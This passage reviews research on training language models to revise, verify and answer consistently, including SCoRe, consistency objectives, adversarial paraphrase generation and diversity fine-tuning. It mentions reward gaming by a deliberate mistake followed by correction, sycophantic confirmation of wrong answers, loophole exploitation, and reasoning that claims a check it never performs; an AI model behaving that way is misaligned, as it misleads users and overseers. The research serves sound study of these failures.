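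The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling. A different threshold might have lost fewer right answers. Altinisik and colleagues also note that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often misjudged whether their own samples agreed. VeriFY's training examples, by contrast, used verdicts from a larger model.

The self-checking that models learned also carried over unevenly to new questions. On HotpotQA, VeriFY cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 46.7% to 25.9% and its right answers from 37.0% to 30.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, right answers fell by 4.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.5. Training examples also transfer poorly between model families. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 28% of trivia questions after training on its own examples, but on only 0.3% after training on Gemma's. This is likely because the two models are uncertain about different facts.

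When a model trained with VeriFY is used, it writes the whole check in one pass, so it can see its first answer while answering the verification question. The joint variant of Chain-of-Verification works the same way, and it performed worst of the method's four variants. VeriFY's training examples include verification answers written without sight of the first answer. This may teach the model to resist the first answer's influence, but the results don't show how far it does.

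### Rewarding a successful revision

Reinforcement learning has a model try many responses and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used it to teach revision, after showing why imitation of good revisions falls short. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash problems from MATH and asked it to fix any error in its first solution. These are percentages of all problems:

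| Fine-tuning examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful repairs | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

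Before training, the recovery rate was about 10% and the harm rate 30%. Training the model only to imitate repairs left it too willing to change right answers. Adding examples in which right answers were kept reduced the harm, but in the last row the model neither corrected wrong answers nor spoiled right ones. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model gives its best answer first and then makes only superficial changes or none.

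A second problem is that fine-tuning changes the model's mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at repairing a fixed set of old errors but worse at repairing its new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model always trains on its current answers.

A simple reward for right answers would still permit empty revisions, since a model can earn full marks by solving the problem first and repeating the solution. Kumar and colleagues add a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

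reward = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁).

With *α* set to 2 for illustration, the rewards are:

| First and second answers | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus makes correcting a wrong answer earn much more reward than revising it without fixing it, and it penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also creates an odd incentive, because a deliberate mistake followed by a correction earns more than two right answers. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages this. The method, called SCoRe, begins with a stage that trains only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the original model would write, so that the model has realistic mistakes to practise correcting.

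SCoRe changed the effect of revision on MATH from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, so most of the 15.6-point improvement came from eliminating the loss. In another test, using part of a fixed number of samples for revisions worked better than using all of them for new solutions. Many studies of prompted revision leave out this comparison.

The training needs an answer key, but the finished model does not, so the result avoids the flaw Huang and colleagues found in early tests of self-correction. The tasks were mathematics and programming, where software can mark answers and a model can find mistakes by rechecking its steps. In one example, the model first gave the remainder of 4 × 6 × 8 divided by 7 as 1, then corrected it to 3. There is no comparable way to check an obscure date.

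*S²R* (2025) first trains a model to imitate examples of attempting a problem, checking the attempt and trying again if the check fails. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this behavior by rewarding either the final outcome or the individual steps. The method aims to give weaker models some of the benefits of long reasoning.

### Checking inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models often check and correct their work before they answer, without being asked. Training that rewards only the final answer can encourage this, because correcting a mistake raises the reward.

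Most evidence on how much these checks contribute is indirect. They may partly explain why reasoning left fewer but more similar errors in Althoubi's tests. But reasoning also breaks a problem into steps and gives the model more computation, so comparing results with and without it can't isolate the effect of checking. A better test would track the provisional answers within the reasoning and count how many wrong ones the model corrects and how many correct ones it replaces with wrong ones.

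Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it checked its answer, because the written steps may not be what determined that answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that nothing guarantees that the steps match the process that produced the answer. For example, a model can write "let me check that" and then repeat its claim.

### Rewarding the same answer under every wording

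Most training scores each response separately, so it never directly penalises a model for answering 1894 to one wording and 1887 to another. Pres and colleagues argue that training should also score the relation between responses. For two prompts *x*₁ and *x*₂ with responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, they define

*φ* = **1**[*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) → *S*(*y*₁, *y*₂)] − 1.

For paraphrases, *R* means that the prompts ask the same thing and *S* means that the responses are equivalent. The score *φ* is −1 if the prompts match and the responses don't, and 0 otherwise. One version of the full objective is

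maximise *L* + *λ* E[*φ*],

where *L* is an ordinary training objective, such as matching known answers, E[*φ*] is the average of *φ* over sampled responses, and *λ* sets the weight of agreement.

A small calculation shows why *L* matters. Suppose a model dates the Tarn Head lighthouse to 1887 with probability *p* and to 1894, the right year, otherwise, under both of two wordings. Two answers then match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so

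E[*φ*] = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² − 1.

The slope of this expression is 4*p* − 2, which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. If the model starts with a 60% chance of answering 1887, training on agreement alone pushes that chance towards 100%. The score rises from −0.48 towards its maximum of 0, even though the model is only giving the same wrong answer more consistently.

Now let *L* be the probability of the right answer, 1 − *p*. The slope becomes −1 + *λ*(4*p* − 2). At *p* = 0.6, this is negative if *λ* is below 2.5, so training moves the model towards 1894. But this correction requires the lighthouse's date to be among the known answers. For a fact outside the labelled data, training may push the model only towards agreement.

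### Practising on difficult rewordings

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) supply known answers for every wording and focus on finding paraphrases that cause wrong answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to write these paraphrases. The first stage rewards paraphrases that keep the original meaning and differ from the others in their batch. The second stage adds a reward for paraphrases that lead another copy of Qwen2.5 3B to a wrong answer on a question it originally got right. A paraphrase gets no reward if DeepSeek-V3 judges that it changes the meaning.

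The paraphrases also caused errors in models that played no part in the training. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 fail on 9.9% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. When it was given five paraphrases of each question, at least one made it fail on 26%. For Qwen2.5 3B, the figures were 40% and 87%. Because the paraphrases were deliberately difficult, these rates don't estimate how often ordinary users would see such failures.

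Some of the failures may come from paraphrases that changed the question. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 rated 87% of single paraphrases as keeping the meaning, while people reviewing a sample put the figure at 83%. A paraphrase that changes the question is especially likely to produce an apparently wrong answer, and GPT-5's failure rate on that test was only 6.2%, so a few bad paraphrases could account for a meaningful share of its failures.

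Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on difficult paraphrases from SimpleQuestions, each paired with the right answer. They tested it on up to eight new paraphrases per question:

| Measure | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over paraphrases | 21.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Right under every paraphrase | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
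| Right under at least one | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |

After training, the model was much more likely to answer a question correctly under every wording. Gains were similar when other models wrote the test paraphrases, so it had not merely adapted to one style. But the share of questions it never got right also rose, from 61.7% to 64.6% on SimpleQuestions, so for some facts the training removed the occasional right answer. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but others could have helped a user who tried a second wording.

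The experiment doesn't show that difficult paraphrases are better than easy ones, because it has no comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same facts in ordinary wordings.

### When agreement strengthens a fault

In the lighthouse calculation, training on agreement alone makes a favoured false answer permanent. At the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether something similar happens in practice in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults. They then applied seven methods that encourage consistency without labelled answers, including training a model on the response to which it assigned the highest probability and on its own revised drafts.

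The fault closest to hallucination was sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false claim. The models had learned to confirm correct calculations, and the test was whether they would also confirm a wrong one, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6). Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often made it worse. It usually reduced both the exploitation of loopholes in tasks and broadly harmful behaviour that spread from narrow training.

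Africa and Mani explain the difference by how stable each fault is: pressure for agreement tends to remove brittle behaviour and reinforce behaviour that persists. They also prove a condition for methods that choose the highest-scoring of several responses to a prompt. Let

*η*(*s*) = P(the response is faulty | its score is *s*).

If *η* never falls as the score rises, choosing the top response can't reduce the fault, and adding candidates can only increase it or leave it unchanged. If *η* never rises, the opposite holds. For a factual question, the effect depends on whether higher-scoring responses are more often false. A developer could measure this on labelled questions before training, but a good average could hide questions on which the most consistent answer is wrong.

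Much of the reduction in brittle faults appeared when the researchers fine-tuned models on their own outputs without selecting or revising them. Selection and revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy, although Pres and colleagues cite an earlier paper that found consistency training helps to stop it. The experiments used planted faults, so results for naturally learned falsehoods could differ. The percentages count how many runs improved, not by how much.

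Pres and colleagues accept that a model can satisfy a consistency score in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They propose training for consistency together with ordinary objectives, or limiting how far the model may drift. They also want consistency between different facts as well as different wordings. The lighthouse's false opening date might stay the same under every paraphrase but conflict with the year its builder was born. The conflict exposes an error, but consistency alone doesn't determine which of the two facts training should change.

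### Training for more varied answers

The opposite approach is to make a model's answers vary more, so that its errors are easier to detect. In a pilot for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) had Llama 3 8B answer reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

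They tried two kinds of training, both using varied phrasings of the right answer. Supervised fine-tuning pairs each question with several such phrasings. Direct preference optimisation teaches the model to prefer a list of varied phrasings to a list of near copies. Neither method teaches the model to vary the facts. They hope the trained model will keep a fact the same across phrasings only if it has learned that fact well.

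One question asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The answer is white, but the original model answered "orange" all nine times. After training, its nine answers included deep blue, crimson and gold, and black and gold, and none was right. Grouped by colour, they have an entropy of about 1.7 nats, so a detector would flag them. The model's main answer changed from orange to crimson.

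Li and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed. With supervised training on varied phrasings, the share of hallucinations that passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

This supervised version lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69.3% to 60.8%, although fine-tuning on single answers lowered it further, to 55.5%. The preference method looks safer, because accuracy never fell by more than half a point across three models and three datasets. It also raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in eight of the nine cases.

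Fine-tuning seems to help more than raising the temperature alone. In 18 comparisons at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the best fine-tuned version always had a higher AUROC than the original model, by 0.002 to 0.164. Picking the best version after seeing the results somewhat favours fine-tuning.

The Broncos example also leaves it unclear whether the new variation reveals uncertainty that was already there. The team often wears orange but has no obvious connection with black and gold, so the training may instead have weakened a plausible association. This may not matter for detecting wrong answers, provided that right answers stay stable, but it doesn't give the user a better answer.

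### Do the two aims conflict?

Training a model to give consistent answers conflicts with training it to give varied ones only on questions it gets wrong. Both aim for answers that keep the same meaning when the model is right. When it is wrong, a detector relies on disagreement between the answers to catch the error, and rewarding agreement without labels for correct answers removes that disagreement.

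Developers who know the correct answers can resolve the conflict during training by rewarding agreement only where it is correct. The model still has to generalise to facts outside the training data, and the rise in questions that Qwen3 8B never got right suggests that it may not always generalise well. Yu and colleagues did not report whether the model's wrong answers also became more alike, and Li and colleagues did not test whether their models' answers became more sensitive to rewording.

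Abstention is another option. A model that answers "I don't know" to every wording of a question is consistent, and a single response shows its doubt. VeriFY trains models to do this, but its filter leaves out the repeated errors that Li and colleagues set out to expose. Adding the questions that produce these errors, with abstention as the target, would cover them but could cause needless refusals, as knowledge probing did.

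A system could also use two copies of a model, one to answer and another, fine-tuned to give varied answers, to estimate uncertainty. Li and colleagues tested a version of this by using the fine-tuned model's entropy to predict the original model's errors. This entropy had a higher AUROC than the original model's own entropy in four of nine cases, including all three for Qwen2.5 7B, but in none for Llama 3 8B.
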